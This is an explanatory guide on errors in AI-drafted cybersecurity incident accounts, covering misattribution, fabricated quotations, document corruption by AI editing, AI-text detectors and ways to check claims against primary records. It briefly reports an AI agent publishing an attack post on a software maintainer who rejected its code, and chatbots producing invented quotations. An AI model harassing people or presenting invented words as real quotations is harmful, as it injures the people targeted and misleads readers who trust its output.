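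Attribution is especially prone to error because investigators often revise it. In 2023, criminals stole data from many organisations through a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Meng and colleagues describe an analysis that attributed the theft to a group called Silence because of a link to the Truebot malware. Later evidence pointed only to a different group, Cl0p.

### Defaulting to the usual pattern

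In a second invented incident at Alder, a banking trojan, a program that steals logins for online bank accounts, infects a reception computer. The report names the trojan and describes the stolen logins, but the model writes, "Alder Dental has suffered a ransomware attack." Stories about malware at clinics are very often about ransomware, and the model has followed that pattern instead of the report. A reader would check the backups when the urgent job is to call the bank.

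In tests by Meng and colleagues, a security model called Cyber-Zero attributed suspicious traffic at a financial network to the malware QakBot because the indicators looked similar, but the traffic belonged to IcedID. In the MOVEit case, a model predicted that the damage would stop at a single victim, as in a typical ransomware attack, but the theft spread through suppliers to companies such as the BBC. Models also treated a victim's country or industry as evidence about the attack, when it was only background.

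Training a model on security material may not help with this cause. In the same tests, the specialised models had fewer failures from outdated or conflicting reports than the general-purpose ones, but more from unfamiliar attacks (28% against 22%) and from memorised patterns (18% against 3%). Many of the specialised models were small, which may explain part of the difference.

Different models can also make the same mistake. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) examines 19 false alarms that at least four models raised. The models relied on the names of programs and scripts, which in one case they described as "strongly suggesting credential or keycapture behavior", and on sequences of events that resembled known attacks. Four of the 19 involved activity that even a security team might struggle to classify without more context. The other 15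 are a reason not to treat agreement between models as confirmation.

### What search and supplied documents cure

Search and supplied documents help most with missing facts and outdated claims. If Ellery has published the date of the break-in, a model that finds the report no longer has to guess, and a model that finds Alder's second notice can use the higher count. Meng and colleagues tested two kinds of remedy. One improved the material that the models received, and the other gave them stricter instructions for reasoning, such as asking whether a conclusion would still hold if the victim's industry were different. For general-purpose models, the share of cases with each problem changed as follows:

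| Problem | No remedy | Better material | Stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated evidence | 17.5% | 4.3% | 10.5% |
| Conflicting reports | 25.4% | 6.8% | 14.6% |
| Linking things listed together | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Treating background as evidence | 13.6% | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Unfamiliar attacks | 22.3% | 19.6% | 11.5% |

Better material cut the first two problems by about three quarters but had little effect on unfamiliar attacks. With both remedies, unfamiliar attacks still caused problems in 8% of cases.

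The researchers did much more than run a search to get the large improvement for conflicting reports. Their recommended measures include ranking recent and corroborated sources higher, marking each passage with its source and date, and grouping passages that agree. A chatbot that receives ten search results in a single list has less information to work with, and will probably merge conflicting reports more often than the table suggests.

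Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring still rewards a guess whenever a search finds no clear answer. This is common in the first days after an incident, before anyone has published the details.

Giving a model extra documents can introduce errors. *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well open-weight models write detection rules, which tell a network monitor what traffic should raise an alarm. The models received a description of a network, with its addresses and known vulnerabilities. In some runs they also received proof-of-concept exploits, example code that shows how an attacker could use a vulnerability. Without the exploits, 2.8% of rules contained an address from outside the supplied material or referred to an unrelated vulnerability. With the exploits, 12.9% did, and most of the errors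 were wrong addresses.

The researchers suggest three reasons. The exploits increased the average input from about 7,500 tokens (words or parts of words) to more than 58,000, which gave the models more to mix up. Some exploits contained sample addresses, which a model could copy as if they belonged to the real network. The extra detail may also have led models to write more specific rules than they could get right. The researchers didn't test these explanations separately, and they used models well behind today's best.

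The share of rules with valid syntax rose from 67% to 75%, so the rules looked better on average even though more of them contained invented details. An incident account could go wrong in the same way if a model took an address from a demonstration in an advisory and listed it as an indicator of compromise.

Newer models make better use of the evidence they receive but still make mistakes. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on 25 incident-analysis scenarios with 229 questions, covering areas such as malware and network traffic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71% overall and fully solved 4 scenarios. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 82% and fully solved 8, while GPT-5 scored 81% and fully solved 5. Even Claude 4.5 Sonnet got at least one answer wrong in 17 of the 25 scenarios.

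## Why the errors survive editing

In two cases from 2026, false quotations got past people who were supposed to catch them. Neither case involved a break-in, but a false quotation is a kind of misattribution. Both are unusually well documented because the people quoted could confirm what they had and hadn't said. People wrote the prose in both texts and used AI tools for research, notes or polishing.

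### A book with 26 bad quotations

Steven Rosenbaum, a media entrepreneur, published *The Future of Truth* in May 2026. He had used ChatGPT and Claude, a rival chatbot from the company Anthropic, and said so in the acknowledgments. Five days after publication, a newspaper reporter asked him for the source of a quotation that the book attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up by AI* then described more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations, and they were not all wrong in the same way:

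| Person quoted | What the book printed | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | A comparison of language models to a mirror | She never said it |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two passages from one of her books | Neither is in the book, and both misstate her views |
| Meredith Broussard, professor | A passage from her book *Artificial Unintelligence* | The words are real, but she said them in a 2023 radio interview |
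| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | A description of attacks on truth | The first part is real, but he didn't say the second part in those words |

Rosenbaum at first admitted to "a handful" of bad quotations, but later put the number at 26 in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026). *Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026), the notes to a podcast interview, gives a count of about 20 "AI-fabricated" quotations, possibly because it leaves out real quotations attributed to the wrong source.

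An editor who opened the cited books would have found that the Barrett and Broussard passages weren't in them. The McIntyre quotation needed a more careful check, because a search for its opening words would have succeeded. The book said that Swisher "wrote" her remark, so an editor could have asked where she wrote it.

The editors challenged citations, and according to Rosenbaum the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. The early AI errors were easy to catch because they left traces, such as web links that didn't open, false catalogue numbers for academic papers, or quotations with no source, but the errors that read cleanly survived. A working link shows that a page exists, but someone has to read the page to check that it contains the quoted words. Harbinger reports that about 30 people worked on the book, but adding readers doesn't help much if none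 of them opens the sources.

Rosenbaum also writes that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, a quotation could have been right when an editor checked it and wrong when the book was printed. This explanation fits McIntyre's half-real quotation best, but it doesn't explain why Broussard's real words were attributed to the wrong source.

### A paraphrase printed as a quotation

In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica covered a dispute that began when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of a popular software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an AI agent, a program that acts online on its own. A post under the agent's name then attacked him, and he described the attack on his blog. The Ars article quoted the blog, but some of the quotations weren't in it. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*,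 one quoted him as warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace".

Benj Edwards, one of the article's two reporters, took responsibility in a statement. Slashdot's *Ars Technica's AI Reporter Apologizes For Mistakenly Publishing Fake AI-Generated Quotes* quotes enough of it to reconstruct what happened:

1. Edwards asked an experimental AI tool to extract exact passages from the blog for an outline. The tool refused, probably because the post described harassment.
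2. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why.
3. ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh ended up in the outline notes, where it looked like Shambaugh's own words.
4. Edwards wrote the draft from the notes without comparing the quotations with the blog.

The error could have been caught in the notes if they had marked what Edwards had copied and what a chatbot had produced. It could also have been caught in the draft, because the blog was public and searching for a few words of each quotation would have taken a minute or two. The article had a second byline, but this did not provide a second check. Edwards said that the other reporter, Kyle Orland, had "no role in this error", according to Futurism's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* (2026).

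Contacting the person quoted might also have helped. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Ars had not contacted him and that the quotations were not his. But 404 Media tried to reach him that Friday and got no reply, so Ars might not have heard back in time either.

Ars already had a written rule, explained in its *Editor's Note* (2026), that it would publish AI-generated material only as a clearly labelled demonstration. The rule was little help here because Edwards believed the words were Shambaugh's and so had no reason to apply it.

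Shambaugh first guessed that ChatGPT had failed to open his blog, which blocks AI programs, and had invented quotations instead. By Edwards's account, ChatGPT had the text. It had not been asked for exact quotations, so a paraphrase was a reasonable response. The mistake was copying the paraphrase into the notes without a label. An analyst could make the same mistake by asking a chatbot to explain a supplier's advisory and later copying a line from the answer into a report as the supplier's statement.

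Even the coverage of the retraction contains a discrepancy. TheWrap reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* that Ars removed the story two days after publication, but 404 Media reported that Ars removed it the same day. 404 Media is probably right, since its reporter found the page missing before the editor's note appeared. TheWrap seems to have confused the removal with the note, which did appear two days after publication.

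### What copy-editing compares

Copy editors mostly look for problems they can see in the text itself, such as spelling mistakes, unclear sentences, and names or numbers that change from one page to the next. This catches contradictions, but it can't catch a false statement that is consistent with the rest of the text.

Editing can even make a text worse. In the invented break-in at Alder Dental, the researcher Dana Iyer discovered the theft and the consultancy Ellery investigated it. If a draft has three sentences in which Ellery discovered the theft and one in which Iyer did, an editor without the sources will see a contradiction and will probably change the sentence about Iyer to match the others. That edit makes the account consistent by removing its only correct sentence about the discovery.

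The number of changes is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly the facts were checked. Rosenbaum's 4,000 tracked changes show that people worked hard on the prose, but an editor can rewrite a sentence repeatedly without opening its source.

Editors sometimes miss traces of AI use in the text itself. Columbia Journalism Review mentions a new book by the British commentator Matt Goodwin in which occasional citations appeared to have "ChatGPT" left in their web addresses. An editor could have questioned those citations by reading the addresses, without checking the sources.

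### Wrong names that fit

People often fail to notice a wrong name even when they know the right one. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, after a question in Erickson and Mattson's *From Words to Meaning* (1981): "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answered "two", although they knew that the Ark was Noah's. Participants read the questions aloud, so they hadn't simply skipped the name. The illusion depends on how well the wrong name fits. Moses, like Noah, is a biblical figure with a story about water, so people often miss the error, but almost nobody misses it when the name is Nixon.

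Misattributions in incident accounts usually resemble the Moses illusion, in which readers miss a wrong name because it is similar to the right one. A model that confuses two parties will normally pick another company from the same incident. "Ellery discovered the breach" sounds right because consultancies often discover breaches. Editors would notice if the sentence credited a company in an unrelated business.

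Expertise helps people catch errors, but they still miss some. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise Effects in the Moses Illusion*, gave graduate students in history and biology questions from both fields and told them to watch for errors. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil. (They were searching for gold, in California.) The students missed fewer errors in their own field than in the other, but they still missed some, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined.

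These experiments tested people on short general-knowledge questions, not on editing a report. An editor of an incident account is probably worse off in one respect. The participants knew the right answer and failed to use it, but an editor who has never heard of Ellery or Iyer has nothing in memory to check the sentence against, however carefully they read.

### Fluent text and suspicion

Awkward writing can make readers more alert to errors. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) printed the Moses question in either a plain font or one that was hard to read. 88% of participants missed the error in the plain font, and 53% missed it in the hard-to-read one. The researchers attribute the difference to people reading more carefully when a text is hard to process.

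The experiment was small, and results of this type have not held up well elsewhere. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined results from more than 7,000 people and found that hard-to-read fonts did not improve their answers to a different set of trick questions. Printing a draft in a hard-to-read font is therefore not a reliable way to find its errors.

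Studies of machine translation are closer to the task of editing an AI draft. Older translation programs often produced broken sentences, so readers could see where to look for errors. Newer neural programs write smoothly even when they get the meaning wrong. In *The Impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by Student Translators* (2019), Yamada compared students' corrections of Google's neural output with corrections of its older system's output from an earlier experiment. The errors in the neural output were more like those a person would make, and the students corrected a smaller share of them. The size of the difference is uncertain because the students were not professionals and the results came from two separate experiments.

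Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, studied readers rather than editors, showing them translations that were either clumsy or smooth but misleading. The clumsy ones damaged trust more. This was a pilot study, but it suggests that readers lose trust more readily over bad style than bad content, perhaps because they can judge the style without knowing the original.

AI drafts of incident summaries read just as smoothly, and Google's analysts rarely complained about their readability. An editor who looks for sentences that read badly will find few to fix and may conclude that the draft is nearly finished.

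### Deference and fatigue

People also check less when a machine seems to be doing the job. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some also had a computer aid that pointed out events needing a response. The aid was usually right but missed a few events, while the gauges were always correct. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. Those with the aid seem to have relied on it to tell them when to look at the gauges.

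A cockpit simulation differs from editing in many ways, so the link to AI drafts is an inference. People who use AI at work show signs of something similar. ITPro's *‘LLMs are unreliable delegates’* cites research in which half of software developers did not check AI-generated code.

Deference to a chatbot can persist even in someone with every reason to be careful. In the article on his book's errors, which included misattributed quotations, Rosenbaum describes asking ChatGPT for OpenAI's position on truth and prints the answer above the words "ChatGPT, OpenAI". A chatbot's output is not a statement by the company that made it, so a reader who took the answer as OpenAI's position would be misattributing it.

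It is harder to keep looking for errors when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage at an airport. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. If editing works in the same way, then as models make fewer errors, editors will miss a larger share of those that remain. The total number missed could still fall because there would be fewer errors, but an editor who has found nothing wrong in twenty drafts would be more likely to miss an error in the next one than an editor who finds errors often.

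Tiredness also makes errors easier to miss. Edwards was working from bed with a fever and very little sleep when the paraphrase got into the article. Incident teams often write their accounts after several bad days, and an analyst who has spent hours on the case may treat the summary as paperwork.

Checking also conflicts with using AI to save time. A model can draft a paragraph in seconds, but comparing every name, number and date in it with a source can take longer than writing the paragraph without AI, as one participant in Google's study complained. Someone who adopted the tool to save time will be tempted to skip this step, and usually nothing visible will go wrong.

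### AI edits after the fact-check

A model asked to polish or rearrange a checked text can introduce new errors. In the largest test of this, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), Microsoft researchers had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes, subtitles and computer code.

In such a test, it is hard to know what the edited document should look like. The researchers avoided this problem by pairing each task with one that reverses it. For example, the model splits a charity's accounting ledger into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in order of date. A perfect model would end with the original ledger, so any difference is damage done by the model. Each task ran in a new session, so the model could not look back at the original.

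After each pair, a program compared the result with the original on a scale from 0 to 100. It compared content and not wording. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg would cost nothing, while changing it to 800 g would lower the score. The researchers ran ten pairs in a row, or 20 edits:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large failure by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
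| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the score on average. Drops of at least ten points in a single pair of edits account for about 80% of all the damage. A model could return a document almost perfectly several times and then badly damage it in the next round, so an editor who found the first few results clean would have been wrong to trust the rest.

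Weaker models damaged documents mostly by deleting content, which an editor may notice because the document gets shorter or a section disappears. Most of the damage from the strongest models was content that remained but had become wrong. In an incident report, that might be a timeline with the right number of entries and one wrong date.

Several conditions made the errors worse. With GPT 5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens still scored 91.4 after 20 edits, but documents of 10,000 tokens scored 59.9. Removing related but unnecessary files from the model's input raised its score from 71.5 to 77.8. Tasks that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, did more harm than small local changes. Rewriting an incident report by system instead of by day is a whole-document reorganisation.

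Giving the models tools to read and write files and run code did not help. GPT 5.4 scored 68.3 with the tools and 71.5 without them. The tools were basic, however, and a product designed for editing might do better.

The results do not mean that a quarter of the sentences in a polished report will be wrong. The score weights different parts of a document, the tasks were deliberately demanding, and few people put a report through 20 edits without looking at it. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Microsoft Research, 2026), by the same three researchers, describes the benchmark as a stress test with limited human checking between steps and adds that current products can reduce the damage by verifying their own work. Models have also improved quickly. GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 are 16 months apart, and newer models are now in use. For a single round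 of polishing, the loss of 3 to 6 points after two edits is a better guide than the loss after 20, though the tasks tested were harder than correcting style.

A small loss can still matter if it affects a number or a name. Anyone who has an AI tool tidy a text after the fact-check should compare the new version with the checked one, change by change. Ordinary document-comparison software can show these changes. Asking a model whether two versions mean the same is much less reliable. When Laban and colleagues tried this with GPT 5.4, its judgements agreed only moderately with their own measure.

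### When editing works

Editing removes errors under the right conditions. The Google analysts who corrected AI drafts had the incident's ticket to check against, knew the subject, and edited only two or three sentences at a time. Rosenbaum's editors had to edit a whole book with more than 400 citations.

Opening the source makes the biggest difference in catching errors. The Ars reporter was an experienced writer on AI, the article was short and the blog was a click away, but nobody compared the draft's quotations with the blog. Checking would have shown that the words weren't there, and it required no special knowledge.

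Knowledge of the case matters most when the source is ambiguous or the draft is subtly wrong. Barrett could reject her two quotations on their content alone because they described emotions in a way she never would. An editor without a background in psychology would have found them reasonable. Similarly, an engineer at Brightrack, the company that hosts Alder's files, would question a sentence that blamed its servers for a flaw in someone else's software.

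But even someone with first-hand knowledge may need the source to confirm an error. McIntyre told The New York Times that the ideas in the quotations attributed to him agreed with his work, but that to his knowledge he had never used one of the phrases. Only a record of what he had written or said could settle it. Similarly, an analyst who remembers an incident well may suspect that a date or count is wrong but need the record to be sure. The analyst may also read the intended meaning into a sentence that says something else.

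A check covers only the version that the checker saw, so it should follow the last substantial edit, whether by a person or a model. If someone later shortens the text or adds a headline, the checker should reread the affected sentences.

A reader usually can't tell from the finished account how it was checked. American Banker's label on its AI-written bullets, "with editorial review", shows that a person looked at them, but an editor could have reviewed them for style alone. A note such as "we compared names, dates and figures with the company's filing of 3 June" would be much more useful, because it names the source so that a reader can repeat the comparison.

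## Choosing which claims to check

Few accounts include a note on how anyone checked them, so readers have to decide what to check. In *Fact-checking 101*, a guide for journalists, Borel recommends marking every fact in a story and confirming each one, including those the checker feels sure of. An administrator with an hour to decide whether to patch a server can't do that. When resources are limited, Borel would start with anything that could create legal liability, tricky technical explanations, and details that are easy to look up but easy to get wrong.

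### Quick checks from outside the page

Before checking individual claims, a reader can usefully spend two or three minutes finding out who publishes the account, when they last updated it, and whether it links to first-hand documents, such as the victim's notice or the supplier's advisory. An account with no publisher, date or links may still be right, but a reader would have to check all of it from scratch.

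A page can also do well on all three questions and still mislead. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford students evaluate live websites. One task compared articles on bullying from two groups of American pediatricians. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members, while the American College of Pediatricians is a splinter group with an estimated 200 to 500 that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but 60% of the students chose the College, and half of the historians didn't clearly choose either.

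The fact-checkers left the College's page after an average of 32 seconds and looked up the organisation in new browser tabs, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. Most of the historians stayed on the site and judged it by what they saw. Seven of the ten historians commented on the article's references, which they took as a sign of quality. A model can also produce a list of references, so readers should open some of the links before counting them in an account's favour. An article in the education magazine Kappan warns that checklists about a page's own features, such as whether its address ends in .com or .org, can mislead students. The three questions above have the same weakness unless the reader looks for the answers outside the account.

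Studies suggest that people can learn this habit, but the results are uneven. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 experiments on teaching people to judge sources. Training improved results by 0.42 standard deviations on average, and lateral reading had the largest effect, at 0.55. However, the results varied so much that a new study of lateral reading could plausibly find anything from a small harm to a large benefit. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a trial with 2,666 German adults in which the gains were small, and two weeks later the trained groups no longer differed measurably from the control group. A written reminder to check the publisher is therefore probably more dependable than past training.

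Searching online can also make a false account more convincing. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues ran five experiments in which people searched online to evaluate false news articles (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2023). They estimate that searching made people about 20% more likely to believe the articles. The effect came mainly from people whose searches returned low-quality pages. In the first days after an incident, a search for an account's main claim may return mostly copies of that account. It is safer to search for the publisher's name or the victim's own notice.

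### Whether a model wrote the text

Readers can use an AI-text detector to check whether an account is entirely AI-written, and the best detectors are now very good at this. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested several on about 36,000 documents. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 9,687 English texts written by people, and Gemini flagged one.

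Often an analyst establishes the facts of an incident and a model writes or polishes the account. Detectors are less consistent on such mixed texts. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model polish 642 published abstracts. Two detectors, GPTZero and an older version of Pangram, flagged between 38% and 80% of the polished versions, depending on the detector and the age of the abstract. After the researchers ran the AI rewrites through a tool designed to evade detection, the detectors flagged about 4% or fewer.

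The two products can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that they gave conflicting labels to 118 of 1,000 news articles. The false alarm rate also depends on how a user treats uncertain results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence labels were counted as AI.

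Even a perfect detector wouldn't show whether an account is true, because it examines only the wording and doesn't compare claims with the incident. A person wrote the Ars Technica article with the false quotations, so a detector that labelled it "human" would have been right. A model's summary of an up-to-date advisory may have no errors. Authorship matters somewhat, since unedited AI summaries had far more factual problems than human ones in Google's study. But a label for the whole text doesn't show which claims are wrong, so the reader still has to check the claims.

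### Splitting an account into claims

Suppose an AI-written account of the invented theft from Alder Dental includes this paragraph:

> Alder Dental learned on 3 June that an intruder had copied 40,000 patient files from servers it rents from Brightrack. The intruder used a flaw in versions 7.0 to 7.3 of the file-transfer program Corvane. The consultancy Ellery discovered the breach when the files appeared for sale online. Version 7.4 fixes the flaw, and customers who install it don't need to do anything else.

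To split it, take each sentence and ask whether one part could be false while the rest stayed true. If so, the parts are separate claims. The four sentences contain ten:

1. Alder learned of the theft on 3 June.
2. An intruder copied patient files.
3. The number of files was 40,000.
4. The files were on servers that Alder rents from Brightrack.
5. The intruder used a flaw in Corvane.
6. The flaw affects versions 7.0 to 7.3.
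7. Ellery discovered the breach.
8. The files appeared for sale online.
9. Version 7.4 fixes the flaw.
10. Customers who install version 7.4 need to do nothing else.

Three of these are wrong. The investigators said that the intruder *may* have copied *up to* 40,000 files; the researcher Dana Iyer discovered the breach; and Corvane's advisory also tells customers to change any passwords stored in the program. The third sentence shows why splitting helps, because a reader who confirms that the files were for sale could easily mark the whole sentence as correct, including the false part about Ellery.

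Each claim should name its parties instead of using "it" or "they", and should keep qualifiers such as "may" and "up to" if the account has them. A claim is small enough when a single passage in a source could settle it. Software can split an account into claims, but splitting a paragraph by hand takes only a few minutes.

### Ranking the claims

Which claims to check first should depend on how serious a mistake would be, how often that kind of claim is wrong, and how long the check takes. Professional fact-checkers give most weight to something like the first factor. For *Misinformation as a Harm*, Sehat, Li and Nie (2023) interviewed 23 fact-checkers and found that judging potential harm was central to how they chose claims.

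A simple way to combine the three is to score each from 1 (low) to 3 (high), multiply cost by likelihood of error, and divide by time. An administrator at another company that uses Corvane might put these five claims at the top:

| Claim | Cost of a mistake | Likelihood of error | Time to check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Versions 7.0 to 7.3 are affected | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 10. No further action needed | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
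| 9. Version 7.4 fixes the flaw | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 5. The intruder used a flaw in Corvane | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3. 40,000 files | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The scores are rough guesses, meant only for deciding the order in which to check claims. A reader who is going to act on a claim should check it even if that takes a phone call and half a day.

A lawyer for one of Alder's patients would score the same claims differently. Who ran the servers and whose software had the flaw would come first, followed by the number of files. Across different readers, four kinds of claim usually end up near the top:

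- Required action, because readers follow it directly. An administrator who trusts claim 10 will leave stolen passwords in use.
- Affected versions, because someone whose version is outside the stated range will probably not patch.
- The scope of the damage, because it determines whom to notify and how urgently. It also tends to change, as SonicWall's figure did.
- Parties and their roles, because readers use them to assign blame and decide whom to contact, and a wrong name from the same incident is easy to miss.

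Even official databases can list the wrong affected versions. An advisory often links to the code change that fixed a flaw but rarely to the one that introduced it, so someone has to work out the first vulnerable version. In *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a tool that traces a fix back to the change that introduced the flaw. They used it to look for errors in the US National Vulnerability Database and reported 16 wrong version records, all of which its maintainers confirmed and corrected.

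The supplier's advisory is usually the better place to check. According to *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (2026), suppliers often give precise details of affected versions, workarounds and backports, which are fixes copied into older versions. An old version with a backported fix can be safe even though its number falls within the affected range.

### What a spot check can show

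Some readers will prefer to pick a few claims at random and trust the rest if those are right. This is weaker than it sounds. Suppose an account has 30 claims, 3 of them wrong, and a reader checks 10 at random. The chance that the first is correct is 27 in 30. If it is, the chance for the second is 26 in 29, and so on:

27/30 × 26/29 × … × 18/21 ≈ 0.28

The reader therefore has a 28% chance of finding none of the errors. If the account has only one wrong claim, the chance of missing it is 67%:

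| Claims checked, out of 30 | Chance of missing the only error | Chance of missing all 3 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 57% |
| 10 | 67% | 28% |
| 15 | 50% | 11% |
| 20 | 33% | 3% |

The reader doesn't know how many errors there are and has to estimate the number from the results of the checks. If a share *p* of the claims in a very long text is wrong, the chance that ten random checks find no errors is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%, so ten clean checks rule out only error rates above that level at 95% confidence. For an account of exactly 30 claims, ten clean checks are still consistent with 6 errors among the 20 unchecked claims.

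For larger samples, the upper limit after *n* clean checks is about 3/*n*. Getting it down to 5% takes about 60 clean checks, and most accounts contain fewer claims than that. The same rule applies to published tests. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero each labelled 200 out of 200 human-written texts correctly, which is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 1.5%.

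These calculations don't apply to a ranked check, because the reader chose the claims for their importance and likelihood of error. If the five claims in the administrator's table are right, the administrator can act on them, but this doesn't give an error rate for the other claims. Two errors among the five wouldn't mean that 40% of the account is wrong either, because the ranking favours claims that are often wrong.

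When a decision depends on one account, a ranked check is almost always a better use of time than a random one. A random check suits someone judging a source of many accounts, such as a security team deciding whether to keep using an AI drafting tool. The team could draw 60 claims at random from a month of reports. It should number the claims and have a computer pick, because people tend to choose claims that stand out.

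### When to stop

A serious error is one that would change what the reader does or that credits an act to the wrong party. A misspelt street name is not serious, and the reader can correct it and carry on. This rule covers most cases:

1. If all the claims that matter for the decision are right, stop checking and use the account for that decision only.
2. After one serious error, check every other claim that the reader plans to act on or repeat, along with any claim about the same party or from the same source.
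3. After a second serious error, drop the account and read the primary record. Do the same after a single error in the required action or the affected versions, or if a source that the account relies on doesn't exist.

Finding one error justifies this much extra work because, in a random check of ten claims, it raises the upper limit on the estimated error rate from 26% to 39%.

Sometimes it is better to skip the account altogether. If checking ten claims would take 40 minutes, at four minutes each, and the supplier's advisory and the victim's notice take 15 minutes to read, the reader should start with the advisory and the notice.

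The administrator in the example finishes quickly. Corvane's advisory confirms the affected versions in claim 6, but its instruction to change stored passwords contradicts claim 10. Because this error concerns the required action, the administrator drops the account and follows the advisory. The administrator never finds out that Ellery didn't discover the breach, and doesn't need to know that to secure the server. But forwarding the account to colleagues would spread that error along with the others.

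## Finding the primary record of an incident

The administrator in the last example dropped the account and read the supplier's advisory. An advisory is part of an incident's primary record, the first-hand documents written by the parties involved and by the authorities they report to. No single document covers everything. Corvane's advisory lists the versions to patch, but it can't tell a patient of Alder Dental whether the intruder copied her file. A reader should usually try the documents in this order:

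| Document | What it can settle | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's disclosure | What the victim says happened and when it found out | Who was at fault |
| Supplier's advisory | Affected versions, the fix and any other required action | Which customers the attackers reached |
| CVE record and the US National Vulnerability Database | Which flaw an identifier refers to | Whether anyone used the flaw in this incident |
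| CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities | That CISA has evidence of attacks using the flaw | Who was attacked, or that an unlisted flaw is safe |
| US securities filing | What a listed company told investors, and on what date | Most technical details |
| Breach-notification register | How many people the victim reported as affected | How the attackers got in |
| EU incident reports | Very little for the public, because they go to authorities | |
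| Court papers | What each side alleges and what the court decides | Whether an untested allegation is true |

### The victim and the supplier

The victim's own website is a better place to find its disclosure than the links in the account, which may lead to an old copy or to another article. The victim is the best source for what it knew and when, but a weaker one for the cause, especially if it blames another company, as Marquis blamed SonicWall.

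The supplier's advisory matters most to anyone running the product. Suppliers often update an advisory at the same address, so returning readers should reload the page. If the supplier was also the victim, as SonicWall was, one page may serve as both disclosure and advisory. The page's instructions can be reliable even if its description of the supplier's failure is incomplete.

### CVE records and the National Vulnerability Database

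MITRE and a group of authorised organisations, which NIST describes as vendors and researchers, assign CVE identifiers. A vendor therefore often writes both the CVE record and the advisory for its own product, so agreement between the two may not be independent confirmation.

NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which lists every CVE record. It used to analyse all of them and add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April 2026 it would do this only for priority groups. The agency had analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still couldn't keep up. Four changes affect anyone who uses the database to check an account:

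- Flaws outside the priority groups still appear, but NIST has not scheduled them for analysis. The same applies to backlogged records published before 1 March 2026.
- If the organisation that submitted a record gave a severity score, NIST no longer routinely adds its own. The only score may be the supplier's.
- When someone changes a record that NIST has already analysed, NIST looks at it again only if it knows that the change materially affects its analysis. A product list can therefore be out of date.
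- Users can ask NIST by email to analyse a flaw, but it will do so only as resources allow.

A missing score is not evidence that a flaw is minor. NIST warns that its criteria may not catch every flaw with a potentially high impact.

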